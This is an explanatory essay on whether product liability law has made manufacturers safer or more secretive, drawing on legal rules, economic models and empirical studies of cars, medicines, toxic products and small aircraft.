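# Did liability make past industries safer or more secretive? Evidence from cars, medicines and tobacco, and what it predicts for AI labs

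## What can the threat of a lawsuit change inside a company?

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products or missing warnings. In the United States it is mostly state law. It expanded in the 1960s and 1970s, when courts made it much easier for injured people to win, and from the 1980s many state legislatures limited what plaintiffs could recover. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes the dispute behind these changes, in which consumer advocates value strong liability as an incentive to make safe products, while manufacturers and their insurers consider many judgments unwarranted or excessive. Makers of cars, medicines and cigarettes have long faced such suits, and companies that develop advanced AI models now face the prospect of them.

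The economist W. Kip Viscusi explains how the threat of a lawsuit could make a company safer. Damages raise the cost of selling an unsafe product, so a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. But what a company pays also depends on what injured people can prove. It can therefore lower its liability exposure (how likely it is to be sued for harm, and how much it would then pay) either by removing a danger or by making the danger harder to prove. *The Efficiency of the Tort System as a Mechanism for Deterrence*, Justia's reprint of part of a 2003 Congressional Budget Office study, warns that companies may find ways to cut their exposure without reducing the actual risk.

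### From an injury to a payment

In *Ford Motor Co. v. Bartholomew*, one of the cases in the Congressional Research Service's overview, a driver was severely injured when her car rolled backwards. Her expert witness testified that the transmission could appear to be in "Park" without having fully engaged. A suit like this begins with a complaint, in which the injured person (the plaintiff) describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court for relief, usually money. Discovery may follow, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* describes discovery as a way for both sides to gather evidence before trial. Discovery also lets people outside a manufacturer read its files.

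The federal rules on discovery, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, let a party obtain any material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial. The main exception is legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers and, ordinarily, work that a party prepares for litigation. A company that withholds a document as privileged must say so and describe the document well enough for the other side to contest the claim. A plaintiff can therefore obtain a safety study that engineers commissioned to improve a product, but may not be able to obtain a similar study that lawyers commissioned because they expected a suit.

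Evidence that a company gives a plaintiff's lawyers may never become public. Judges can order the parties to keep trade secrets and confidential research secret, or to file them under seal. Most cases then end without a public hearing of the evidence. Beider and Elliott (2003) report in *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability*, a Congressional Budget Office study, that 97 percent of the tort cases (suits over wrongful injury) that ended in federal district courts in fiscal year 2000 did so before a verdict. Cases usually settle, and the terms typically remain private.

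If the case goes to trial, the plaintiff must persuade the jury that her account is more likely true than not. She can recover medical expenses, lost earnings and money for pain and suffering, and sometimes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish and deter. Ordinary awards are smaller than the famous ones. In a set of large counties in 1996, plaintiffs won 48 percent of the state-court tort cases that reached a verdict, and the median award was $31,000, though in asbestos cases it was $309,000. One award of that size would hardly matter to a car maker, but a faulty design is repeated in every car of that model, and each car could injure someone who sues.

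### What the injured person must prove

What the plaintiff has to prove depends on what was wrong with the product. A manufacturing defect is a production error that makes a unit differ from its design. For example, a cigarette lighter's child-safety latch might fall out. California's model jury instruction for this claim, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025), requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant made or sold the product, that the product had the defect when it left the defendant's hands, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the defect was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The plaintiff does not have to prove that the company was careless or knew about the defect. This is called strict liability. The California Supreme Court established it in 1963 in ruling for a man whose power tool had thrown a piece of wood at his forehead,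 although the lower court had found no negligence.

A design defect affects the whole product line. The usual test weighs the danger against the cost of designing it away. In the version given by the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative could have reduced the product's "foreseeable risks of harm" (quoted in a 2014 NYU Law course outline). Because the risks must be foreseeable, the company's knowledge becomes part of the case.

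A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger or how to avoid it. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff must prove, among other things, that the risk was "known or knowable" in light of generally accepted scientific knowledge when the defendant sold the product. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician who worked at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976, sued asbestos manufacturers over his lung disease. The court allowed the manufacturers to try to show that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. It reasoned that liability for unknowable risks would make a manufacturer the insurer of everyone who used its product. In an earlier case, it had also worried that such liability would discourage companies from developing new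 products.

A plaintiff can also sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, either alongside strict liability or instead of it. For a missing warning, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025) requires proof that the company "knew or reasonably should have known" of the danger and that a reasonable manufacturer would have warned of it. Strict liability does not require the second point. The two claims are close enough that the legal scholar Keith Hylton (2013), in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*, treats failure to warn as a kind of negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service, many courts also apply negligence principles to designs and warnings while calling the standard strict liability.

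### What the company knew

A company cannot escape an ordinary claim just by staying ignorant. California courts hold a manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert in its field and presume that it has kept up with scientific discoveries. The duty to warn of a drug's side effects lasts as long as the drug is in use, so it covers risks discovered after the first sale. Ignorance protects a company more when its product is new and only its own tests could reveal the danger. A plaintiff may argue that a careful company would have run those tests, but she must then prove what they would have found.

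A company benefits much more from not knowing about a danger when it could face punitive damages. California's *Civil Code section 3294* allows them for oppression, fraud or malice, and a ruling by the Santa Barbara County Superior Court quotes the statute's definition of malice, which includes despicable conduct "with willful and conscious disregard for the safety of others". Conscious disregard is hard to prove against a company that didn't know of the danger. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3947. Punitive Damages* also requires clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than "more likely than not", and the evidence must implicate an officer, director or managing agent of the company. A worrying test report is therefore less useful to a plaintiff if only a junior engineer saw it than if a vice president did. Lawyers use discovery to look for evidence that senior people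 knew, and the suits over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank in the 1970s made that search famous.

### Looking, fixing, recording and disclosing

Liability can affect at least four decisions inside a company: whether to look for dangers, whether to fix them, whether to write them down and keep the records, and whether to tell regulators, customers or the public. The first two make up safety investment. "Safer" and "more secretive" are too coarse to describe how a company might respond across all four.

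The expert standard encourages a company to test its products for dangers, since a court may treat it as having known about them anyway. But the punitive standard discourages testing, because a test that finds a danger gives the company the knowledge that a plaintiff needs to prove.

Fixing a defect prevents future injuries and claims, but the change can look like an admission that the old version was unsafe. In the *Bartholomew* trial, the jury heard evidence that Ford knew its transmission was defective and had modified it in later models. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 reduces this risk by barring plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove fault. Thais Richardson explains in *The Proposed Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 407* (1996) that the rule's main purpose is to encourage safety improvements by removing the fear that they will count against the defendant in court.

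This protection is incomplete because the rule covers only measures taken after the injury in the suit. Richardson criticised this limit, and the commentary to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014), a state version, spells it out. When thousands of people own a product, a redesign made after one owner's accident comes before another's, and the later victim's lawyers may be able to use it as evidence. Investigations have even less protection, because courts generally do not count reviews and studies after an accident as remedial measures, according to vLex's *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, an extract from a treatise on evidence. A company that investigates an accident and then repairs the fault may therefore keep the repair from the jury but still have to hand over the investigation.

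Internal records can help a company by letting engineers learn from earlier mistakes and by showing a jury that the company took care. They can also hurt it, as François Castaing, an engineer who began his career in Europe and then worked in the American car industry, argues in *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice* (1994). In his hypothetical example, an engineer proposes an antilock brake that pulses 20 times a second instead of 5 and costs less to build. A company would want a written record of that idea, but in a suit over the existing brakes, the proposal could become the "smoking gun" that proves the company knew those brakes were deficient.

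The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company reasons both for and against disclosing a risk. An adequate warning can defeat a claim outright, and it costs little compared with a redesign. But it can also tell people who are already injured what caused their injury, which may lead them to sue.

Because the four decisions are separate, a company can improve on one while it gets worse on another. Suppose a maker of pressure cookers receives a few complaints about lids that open too early, and its lawyers warn of suits. The company redesigns the latch for next year's model, but it records the change as a cost saving and does not notify owners of the old model. The lawyers' warning has made new customers safer, but existing owners are no safer than before, and nobody outside the company can learn why the latch changed. A researcher who counted burns among new customers could correctly report that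 the threat of suits made the product safer, and one who read the company's files could correctly report that it led to concealment.

### How researchers study these choices

Researchers cannot directly observe how much care companies take because of liability. Beider and Elliott write that the data to show it generally do not exist. Studies therefore rely on indirect methods, each of which tends to mislead in its own way.

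One approach is to compare states with different laws. The best study of punitive damages that Beider and Elliott could find compared the 46 states allowing punitive damages with the four that did not, and found no evidence that the 46 had fewer environmental and safety torts. They doubted that this settled much. Four states are a small comparison group, and punitive damages should deter only rare, outrageous misconduct, which has little effect on overall injury figures. States also differ in wealth, roads and medical care, and the effects of any of these can be mistaken for an effect of the law.

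A natural experiment compares places or firms where the law changed with others where it did not, before and after the change. The Congressional Budget Office study cites one by Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, who found that spending on certain heart procedures fell after states limited doctors' liability. This is much better evidence of cause than a plain contrast between states, but other events at the time of the reforms can still distort the result. Viscusi counts 12 states that enacted liability reforms in 1985, 22 in 1986 and 12 in 1987, during an insurance crisis that may have changed companies' behaviour on its own. Researchers also have to allow for long-term trends. American road deaths fell from 21.65 per 100 million miles in 1923 to 1.33 in 2008, so almost any law from those decades will seem to have saved lives if the decline is ignored.

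Mock juries allow a cleaner test. Researchers give volunteers versions of an invented case that differ in one fact, such as whether the company had written down the risk, and compare the verdicts. But the volunteers spend about an hour on a case that real jurors might hear for weeks, and no real money changes hands. The method also measures how jurors decide, while a company acts on what its lawyers believe jurors will do.

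Surveys and testimony come closer to the people who make the decisions. In *Overview and Perspectives* (1994), by Jones and Hunziker, an engineer in the private aircraft industry reports that engineering staff sometimes spend 20 percent of their time producing documents for discovery and preparing for suits. Car engineers in the same volume feel constrained about even discussing design changes. These witnesses know the work, but they have an interest in weaker liability, and fear of lawsuits is a more comfortable explanation for a slow repair than cost. Such claims can also be repeated with little support. The Congressional Budget Office study mentions a company that avoids safety research for fear of creating a paper trail, but its only cited source for this is Castaing's essay, whose central example is hypothetical.

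Documents that surface in court are the most vivid evidence of what managers knew and why they kept quiet, and often the only evidence. They come mainly from companies that were sued and lost, or that settled without sealing the papers. The archives rarely include companies that found a danger early and removed it, companies that wrote nothing down, or companies whose settlements sealed the files. Plaintiffs' lawyers also pick out the worst pages. The documents can therefore prove that concealment happened at a particular company, but not how common it was.

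Many injury counts depend on somebody reporting the injury, which biases several of these methods at once. If a lawsuit pushes a drug company to forward every complaint to the regulator, its medicines will look more dangerous that year because the company has become more honest, and they will look safer if fear of suits makes it report fewer complaints. Deaths are harder to miss, since officials record them whether or not a company reports anything, but general death statistics mix people killed by a product with people who died of other causes.

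## Why might the threat of lawsuits make a company look less, write less or say less?

The standard economic argument for liability assumes that a company already knows how dangerous its product is. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives the example of an accident that would cause a loss of 100. If the company takes no care, the probability of an accident is 15 percent, so the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the probability to 10 percent, while high care costs 6 and cuts it to 8 percent. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14. Moderate care is therefore best for society, because high care would cost 3 more but reduce the expected loss by only 2.

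A company that never pays for accidents will take no care, because it would pay for the care and other people would get the benefit. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident it causes, so it compares the totals of 15, 13 and 14 and chooses moderate care, which has the lowest. A negligence rule leads to the same choice. If courts demand moderate care, a company that provides it spends 3 and owes nothing after an accident, while a company that takes no care can expect to pay 15.

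Strict liability requires a court to measure only the harm, whereas negligence also requires it to work out how much care the company took and how much it should have taken (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*). Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in a 1947 ruling: a company is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Under negligence, a company has little reason to pay for precautions that a court cannot observe (Dari Mattiacci and Parisi 2003, *The Economics of Tort Law*). Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A company's search for dangers can be just as hard to observe.

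### When ignorance costs less than a test

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A product has a 20 percent chance of a hidden fault that would do $50 million of harm. A test that would reveal the fault costs $1 million, and a fix costs $10 million. If the company has no internal record of the fault, it ends up paying for 20 percent of the harm. If it has a record, it pays for 80 percent. Its expected costs are:

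- **Not testing:** 20% × 20% × $50 million = $2 million.
- **Testing, and fixing any fault:** $1 million + 20% × $10 million = $3 million.
- **Testing, and leaving any fault:** $1 million + 20% × 80% × $50 million = $9 million.

The company does not test, which saves it $1 million. This is bad for society, because the untested product does $10 million of expected harm, while testing and fixing it would cost $3 million.

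Not testing costs the company $10 million multiplied by the share of the harm that it pays for without a record. Testing is cheaper once that share exceeds 30 percent, because not testing then costs more than $3 million. The 80 percent figure doesn't affect this calculation, because a company that found the fault would spend $10 million on a fix rather than pay $40 million in damages. This company skips the test because it would pay for so little of the harm without a record, not because lawsuits punish companies for knowing about dangers, which is a common complaint.

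A record does more to discourage testing when the company cannot remove the whole danger. Suppose it has already sold the product, and a recall would cost $10 million but reach only half of the owners. If the company tests and finds the fault, it pays $30 million, made up of the recall and 80 percent of the remaining $25 million of harm. Testing and its consequences now cost the company $7 million on average, so it will test only if it would otherwise pay for more than 70 percent of the harm. If the record didn't affect what it paid, that threshold would be 60 percent. Testing is still worthwhile for society because it lowers the average total cost from $10 million to $8 million, but the company has much less reason to look for faults after the sale than before it. Punitive damages add to this problem, because a company that knew about the danger and failed to reach every owner is easier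 to accuse of conscious disregard.

The same example shows why a company might avoid writing things down. Suppose an engineer notices the fault by chance. If she records it, the company can pay $10 million for a fix or $40 million in damages, and it will choose the fix. If she only mentions it over lunch, leaving the fault alone costs $10 million in damages, the same as fixing it. If the fix cost even slightly more, the company would leave the fault in place. A written record can therefore make a company safer by raising the damages for leaving a fault alone, and for the same reason a manager may prefer that nobody creates one. To study how much a record adds to damages, researchers have shown written risk analyses to mock juries.

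### How the wording of the rule changes the result

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, models a company that can choose to find out whether an accident would do a little damage or a lot. The company has no insurance and cares only about its average costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, summarise the result as showing that strict liability leads the company to gather as much information as is best for society, and then to take the right amount of care. Because the company pays for all the harm, it gains exactly what society gains from knowing the danger, since it can then spend heavily on safety only when an accident would do a lot of damage.

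Shavell found that the result under negligence depends on whether the rule judges only how much care the company took or also its decision to stay uninformed. Applying four rules to the illustration, assuming the company can still fix the fault before sale, shows how much the choice of rule matters.

| Rule | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing and fixing | Does the company test? |
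|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and every victim can prove the cause | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, but without company records victims can prove the cause of only a fifth of the harm | $2 million | $3 million | No |
| Negligence, and the company pays only for faults that it knew about and left alone | $0 | $3 million | No |
| Negligence, and the company pays if it should have tested and the court can tell | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |

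A company has the most to gain from ignorance when it is liable only for faults it knew about. Making it liable for failing to test when it should have removes that advantage. Under Learned Hand's formula, a company is negligent if it skips $3 million of testing and fixing that would prevent $10 million of expected harm. But a court can apply the formula only if it can estimate what the missing test would have revealed. Plaintiffs face the same difficulty under California's "knew or reasonably should have known" standard.

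A negligence rule can also push companies to learn too much. Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in 1992 that a company that meets the standard of care escapes all liability, even for accidents its care did not prevent. In Shavell's earlier example, moving from no care to moderate care cuts society's total costs by 2, from 15 to 13, but cuts the company's costs by 12, from 15 to 3. A company that did not know what the court would demand might therefore spend far more on finding out than the information was worth to society. The argument works only if courts hold uninformed companies to the same standard as informed ones.

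Insurance can leave a company worse off for investigating a danger. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that companies dislike risk and that finding out about a danger costs nothing. An uninformed company can insure itself at a premium based on the average danger. If it investigates, its premium depends on what it learns and could rise or fall. The company may avoid investigating because of that uncertainty, even under strict liability. Their earlier work on negligence found that information was always worth having when insurers could not tell which customers had investigated. The argument fits a small manufacturer that one large premium could ruin better than a carmaker that can absorb the cost.

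### Silence and the companies that never looked

A law that forces companies to tell people about a danger can discourage them from looking for it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model companies that each sell a different product and do not know how much harm it does. Each can pay to find out, which costs some companies more than others. A company that finds out can prove the result to customers, for example by having an independent body vouch for its tests. Customers know how harmful such products are on average, but not which companies have investigated. The model first assumes that companies owe nothing for injuries.

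When disclosure is voluntary, companies publish only their good results. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, they can stay silent about bad ones because some companies do not know the quality of their own products, so customers can't be sure that a silent company is hiding something. In an earlier model by Sanford Grossman (1981), every company knows the quality of its product, and customers take silence as a bad sign. The best of the silent companies therefore always gains by disclosing, until no company stays silent.

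Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that half of the companies have not tested their products, which do $10 of harm per unit on average. The other half have tested. Half of those found $2 of harm and published the result, and half found $18 and said nothing. A silent company is then twice as likely to have an untested product as one it knows to be bad, so customers expect about $12.67 of harm from it. That estimate helps companies with $18 products and hurts untested ones. Testing is therefore attractive, because a company can publish a good result to set itself apart from the silent companies, and if the result is bad it can stay silent and be no worse off than before.

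If the law makes disclosure compulsory, customers have no reason to suspect untested companies of hiding bad results, so they expect $10 of harm from them. A company that tests must publish a figure of either $2 or $18. The average is still $10, so the company gains little from testing except the ability to set a price that suits the product. In a version of the model where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the company's gain from the information is only half of society's. Fewer companies therefore test. Customers learn everything that companies know, but companies know less, and Polinsky and Shavell prove that the overall effect can be good or bad. They could not find a simple condition that separates the two cases.

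A lawsuit over a missing warning works much like compulsory disclosure when it penalises a company for keeping quiet about a known danger. Polinsky and Shavell do not model such suits directly. They find that liability for careless manufacture changes nothing, because every company in their model takes the required care and so never pays. Under strict liability, compulsory disclosure makes no difference, because customers expect full compensation and ignore the risk, while companies still want to know the risk so that they can set their prices. A company even gains by publishing bad news if customers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals, and lose their compensation if they don't.

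These results depend heavily on full compensation. A customer who expects to recover a fifth of her losses still cares about the danger, so a company still has a reason to hide it. The model also leaves out the possibility that a disclosure tells injured people whom to sue, an effect researchers have tried to measure for medicines. And compulsory disclosure works only if someone can find out what a company knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least some of the time but that private auditors cannot. They admit that the two assumptions are in some tension, but justify them by pointing out that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Those powers are less useful against a company that kept no records.

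### Settling in secret

A company that has injured people can limit what others learn by settling with them on condition that they keep quiet. A 1988 handbook for attorneys described requests for confidentiality orders in product cases as routine. Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Secrecy and Safety*, model a single company that sells a product in two periods. It starts with a production method of unknown safety and learns from customers' complaints how dangerous the method is. It then either keeps the method or pays to replace it with another of unknown quality. The company is strictly liable, but an injured customer still has to prove that the product caused her injury. She is less likely to succeed if earlier settlements were confidential, because victims cannot share evidence.

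The company keeps the method if the probability that a unit harms nobody is above μ − t/(N × L), where μ is the average safety of a new method, t is the cost of replacing the old one, N is the number of customers, and L is the combined loss from each injury. L is the harm itself plus the two sides' settlement costs, multiplied by the chance that the customer can prove her case. Secrecy lowers that chance and therefore L, so the company will accept a more dangerous method.

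With plausible numbers, this effect is small. Suppose the company has 1,000 customers, each injury does $10,000 of harm, and a settlement costs the two sides $4,000 to negotiate. A new method injures 5 percent of customers on average and costs $500,000 to install. If 75 percent of victims can prove their cases under open settlements and 25 percent under secret ones, a company that settles openly replaces any method that injures more than 8.8 percent of its customers, while one that settles secretly replaces only those that injure more than 9.5 percent.

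The gap is narrow because Daughety and Reinganum assume that customers understand what secrecy means. These customers pay less for a product that may injure them without compensation, so the company bears the cost of injuries even when it pays no damages. If customers knew nothing about the danger, they would not demand a lower price, and the company would weigh only the damages. Leaving settlement costs aside, the thresholds would then become 11.7 percent for the open company and 25 percent for the secretive one. Bystanders such as pedestrians also have no influence on the price of a car. When Daughety and Reinganum add such victims to their model, the company replaces dangerous methods too rarely whether or not it settles in secret.

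Secrecy also reduces safety by changing what customers buy. Customers cannot observe how safe a product is, so they judge it by its price. A safer product costs more, but customers are suspicious of the high price and buy it less often. The average safety of what people buy therefore falls, even if secrecy has no effect on anyone's ability to sue. This hurts the company too, and Daughety and Reinganum find that it would sometimes pay an outside monitor to prove that it settles openly. General Electric once hired an accounting firm to certify that it was keeping a promise about the prices of its turbine generators. But Daughety and Reinganum note that few companies, if any, have made such a commitment about product liability.

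### When only the company could find the evidence

A confidential settlement hides evidence that already exists. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued since *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that a company can also protect itself by never producing the evidence. Toxic products are the clearest case because they leave little to examine. When a car rolled backwards in *Ford Motor Co. v. Bartholomew*, the driver's expert could explain how its transmission had failed. A worker who develops cancer twenty years after handling a solvent has no broken part to show a jury. The worker must first show that the solvent can cause that kind of cancer, which takes animal experiments or studies of many exposed people, and this research may not exist if the manufacturer never paid for it.

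Wagner (2023), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, describes research of this kind as key to a plaintiff's claim about causation, so a company that controls the research can hold off lawsuits. Wagner (2004) adds that the law generally fails to require companies to assess the harm they might be doing, and can subject those that do so to further regulation. When enough money is at stake, she argues, companies not only avoid doing their own research but also pay to discredit public research. A company that stays ignorant still runs the risk that a university or a regulator may do the study instead, and its decision depends on how likely that is. In the illustration, the 20 percent share already includes the chance that somebody else finds the fault.

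Strict liability does not solve this problem, because the plaintiff must still prove that the product injured her. If she can do that from the product itself, as with a pressure cooker whose lid flew off, the company expects to pay whether or not it investigated, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. If the proof can come only from the company's own research, the second row of the table applies even under strict liability, and the company pays for a fifth of the harm and does not test.

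A court could change this by presuming that a product caused the injury whenever its maker had skipped basic tests, leaving the maker to prove otherwise. In the illustration, a presumption that raised the company's expected share from 20 to 40 percent would be enough to make testing financially worthwhile, but companies would sometimes pay for illnesses that their products did not cause. Regulators can instead require tests, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would not discourage testing if the state could perfectly control how much companies investigate. In practice, regulators must decide in advance what to ask for. The American rules that Polinsky and Shavell cite required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to an open flame but not whether the smoke was toxic.

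## Are people safer where it is easier to sue?

If the threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful, fewer people should get hurt where the threat is stronger. Researchers have looked for this pattern for decades and mostly cannot say whether it exists. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021), a chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of Compliance*, draws together reviews of research on seven areas of liability. In six of them, it found no conclusive evidence either way on whether stronger liability reduces harm.

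The exception is the liability of company directors to their own shareholders. Seven studies found that directors take more risks when they have insurance against such suits. For example, their companies are more likely to overpay for acquisitions and to later correct their published earnings. But these suits are over lost money, not injuries. Directors who expect trouble also have more reason to buy insurance, so the insurance may not have caused all the risk-taking.

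Research on drivers is more typical. Some places replaced many lawsuits between drivers with no-fault insurance, which pays injured people directly. If fear of a lawsuit keeps drivers careful, accidents should have increased there. Six of the studies that van Rooij and Brownlee cover found 2 to 15 percent more fatal accidents, and five found no effect.

The evidence on products is thinner than the word "inconclusive" suggests. Van Rooij and Brownlee rely on a review that was almost thirty years old, Dewees and Trebilcock's *The Efficacy of the Tort System and Its Alternatives* (1992), and they count only two product studies in it. Dewees and Trebilcock describe work by the legal scholar George Priest, who found that product accidents fell slightly in some settings and rose slightly in others while lawsuits multiplied. However, the official statistics counted anyone who got hurt while using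 a product, including people who fell off stepladders or cut themselves on kitchen knives. If defects caused 5 percent of such injuries and liability prevented a fifth of those, the total would fall by only 1 percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes between years.

Dewees and Trebilcock also report a 1988 survey by the Conference Board, a business research group. Of the companies that responded, 47 percent said liability costs had led them to improve warnings, and 35 percent had made particular products safer. But 36 percent had dropped product lines, and 21 percent had abandoned product research. The survey can't show whether customers were better off, since the dropped products could have been dangerous or useful.

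### How often injured people sue

One reason liability might have little effect is that most injured people never make a claim. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission found that fewer than 3 percent of 6.7 million people injured while using products had done so. Many of them had no valid claim, but Van Rooij and Brownlee put the figure at 2 to 3 percent even among patients harmed by negligent doctors, who do have valid claims.

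Criminologists have found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, and van Rooij and Brownlee suspect the same is true of damages. They cite a laboratory experiment in which students played a game that rewarded cooperation and could claim damages from players who harmed them. Damages equal to the harm kept the players cooperating only if claims were likely enough to succeed. Otherwise, the damages had to be tripled.

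Under workers' compensation, an employer pays for injuries at work whether or not anyone can prove fault, so payment is much more certain than in a lawsuit. Dewees and Trebilcock concluded that these payments deter accidents more strongly than lawsuits did. This suggests that companies respond to the cost of injuries when they are sure they will have to pay it.

### States without punitive damages

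Beider and Elliott thought the best available study of punitive damages was Viscusi's *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998), which compares states. Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington did not allow punitive damages, so Viscusi checked whether they were more dangerous than the other states. They had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people between 1988 and 1992, against 13.5 elsewhere. They also had fewer accidental deaths, 31.0 per 100,000 people against 35.1. In both groups, 36 percent of factories reported reducing toxic discharges. Viscusi also found no benefit from punitive damages after adjusting for differences such as income and industry, and concluded that courts should stop awarding them against companies in environmental and safety cases. Exxon partly funded the research while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the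 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

The philosopher David Luban objected that a national company may run its business the same way everywhere. If punitive damages in 46 states make such a company more careful, people in the other four benefit too, and comparing the two groups of states would show no difference. Viscusi (1998) replied in *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages* that he had left out nationally marketed products such as cars for this reason, and had chosen local risks such as chemical spills and medical errors, which should depend on the law of the state where they happen. He also pointed out that differences in workers' compensation between states have large effects on deaths at work, so companies do not always behave the same way everywhere.

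This is a reasonable defence of the comparison for chemical plants, but it also means that we can learn little from the study about products sold nationwide. Suppose a company sells the same number of space heaters in each of the 50 states and expects to pay $10 in damages per heater if it leaves out a safety switch. The switch costs $3 and would prevent a third of the fires, saving $3.33 in damages, so the company fits it. Then 25 states halve the damages that people can recover. Expected damages without the switch fall to an average of $7.50 per heater, so the switch would save only $2.50, and the company removes it. Fires increase by half in all 50 states. A researcher who compares the 25 states that changed their laws with the 25 that did not will find the same increase in both groups, even though the legal change caused all the additional fires.

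The company cannot avoid the stricter states' laws by moving its factory, because courts usually apply the law of the place where the customer lives or was injured. To find out what happened, the researcher would have to compare heaters with another product, or heaters before and after the change, and many other things could have affected the number of fires in the meantime.

The other critic was the legal scholar Theodore Eisenberg. He and his colleagues had argued, based on almost 3,000 trials in 75 counties, that punitive awards are more predictable than people think. Predictability matters because a company has no reason to change a design if it cannot tell which designs will lead to punishment. Viscusi replied that Eisenberg's model explained only 12 percent of the variation in whether a court awarded punitive damages at all. A company could also use the model to learn that some types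 of case are riskier than others, but not to learn which of its own product decisions would get it into trouble.

### Deaths after states limited lawsuits

Comparing each state with itself before and after a change in the law avoids some of the problems of comparing different states. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) studied non-traffic accidental deaths from 1981 to 2000, when many states limited what plaintiffs could recover. They estimated that the reforms led to about 24,000 fewer deaths.

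Rubin and Shepherd suggest that high liability costs make protective products and medical care more expensive. If lawsuits become less of a threat, safety equipment and medicines get cheaper, and more emergency doctors may be willing to work in the state. People may also take more care if they expect less compensation. They could not tell from their study which of these effects, if any, had occurred.

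Rubin and Shepherd estimate that limits on product liability were associated with 3.8 percent fewer deaths, and caps on noneconomic damages, which pay for pain and suffering, with 3.5 percent fewer. But they estimate that deaths rose by 4.7 percent where courts began subtracting from the damages whatever the victim's own insurance had paid. They think this is because some injurers then paid almost nothing, which weakened their reason to take care.

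The apparent benefits are fragile. In one check, Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state's death rate to follow its own long-term trend, so that reforms would not look effective just because deaths were already falling faster in the states that adopted them. The effect of limiting product liability then vanished, and the effect of caps on pain and suffering shrank to about 2 percent. Only the increase in deaths where courts subtracted insurance payments remained significant at the 5 percent level. Another check, meant to account for the possibility that death rates influence the laws, implied that changing the rules on interest owed before judgment cut accidental deaths by 58 percent, which is not believable. Rubin and Shepherd nevertheless describe their findings as robust.

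Rubin and Shepherd's companion study, *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), found the opposite overall, with about 7,500 more traffic deaths after the reforms. Both papers rely on state laws, an approach that Rubin and Shepherd acknowledge misses effects on products with national prices, such as medicines.

Some reforms may also strengthen the threat of lawsuits for the people who can prevent accidents. Under joint and several liability, a plaintiff can collect the whole award from any defendant, however small its share of the blame, so a careless doctor may leave a wealthy hospital to pay. If each defendant pays only its own share, the hospital owes less but the doctor may owe more. *Accidental death and the rule of joint and several liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) found that accidental deaths fell after states limited the rule, and suggests that people who might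 cause accidents had become more careful. Rubin and Shepherd found no significant change after the same reform, so this evidence is not settled either. But a fall in deaths after "tort reform" doesn't necessarily mean that liability was useless, because the reform may have made some people liable for more.

### Older aircraft

The General Aviation Revitalization Act, which Congress passed in 1994, gave researchers an unusually clean test of one part of the problem. It ended most product liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old, and about two thirds of small aircraft were affected immediately. Manufacturers had faced claims over planes built decades earlier. Typical manufacturers went from as many as 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

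*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) compared planes older than 18 years with younger ones, before and after the law, using records of 20,000 sampled aircraft from 1982 to 2003. After allowing for differences in age, model and year of construction, it found that an older plane's yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent, from 0.74 to 0.66 percent. The published version puts the fall at 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

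Manufacturers could not have caused this improvement, because they had designed and built the planes long before. Helland and Tabarrok attribute it to owners and pilots, who became more careful when they could no longer sue. This is the reverse of moral hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else will pay. After the law passed, owners retired old planes sooner and flew less at night. In accidents that investigators blamed only on the weather, crews were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed flight plans, and the planes were more likely to have had a recent inspection.

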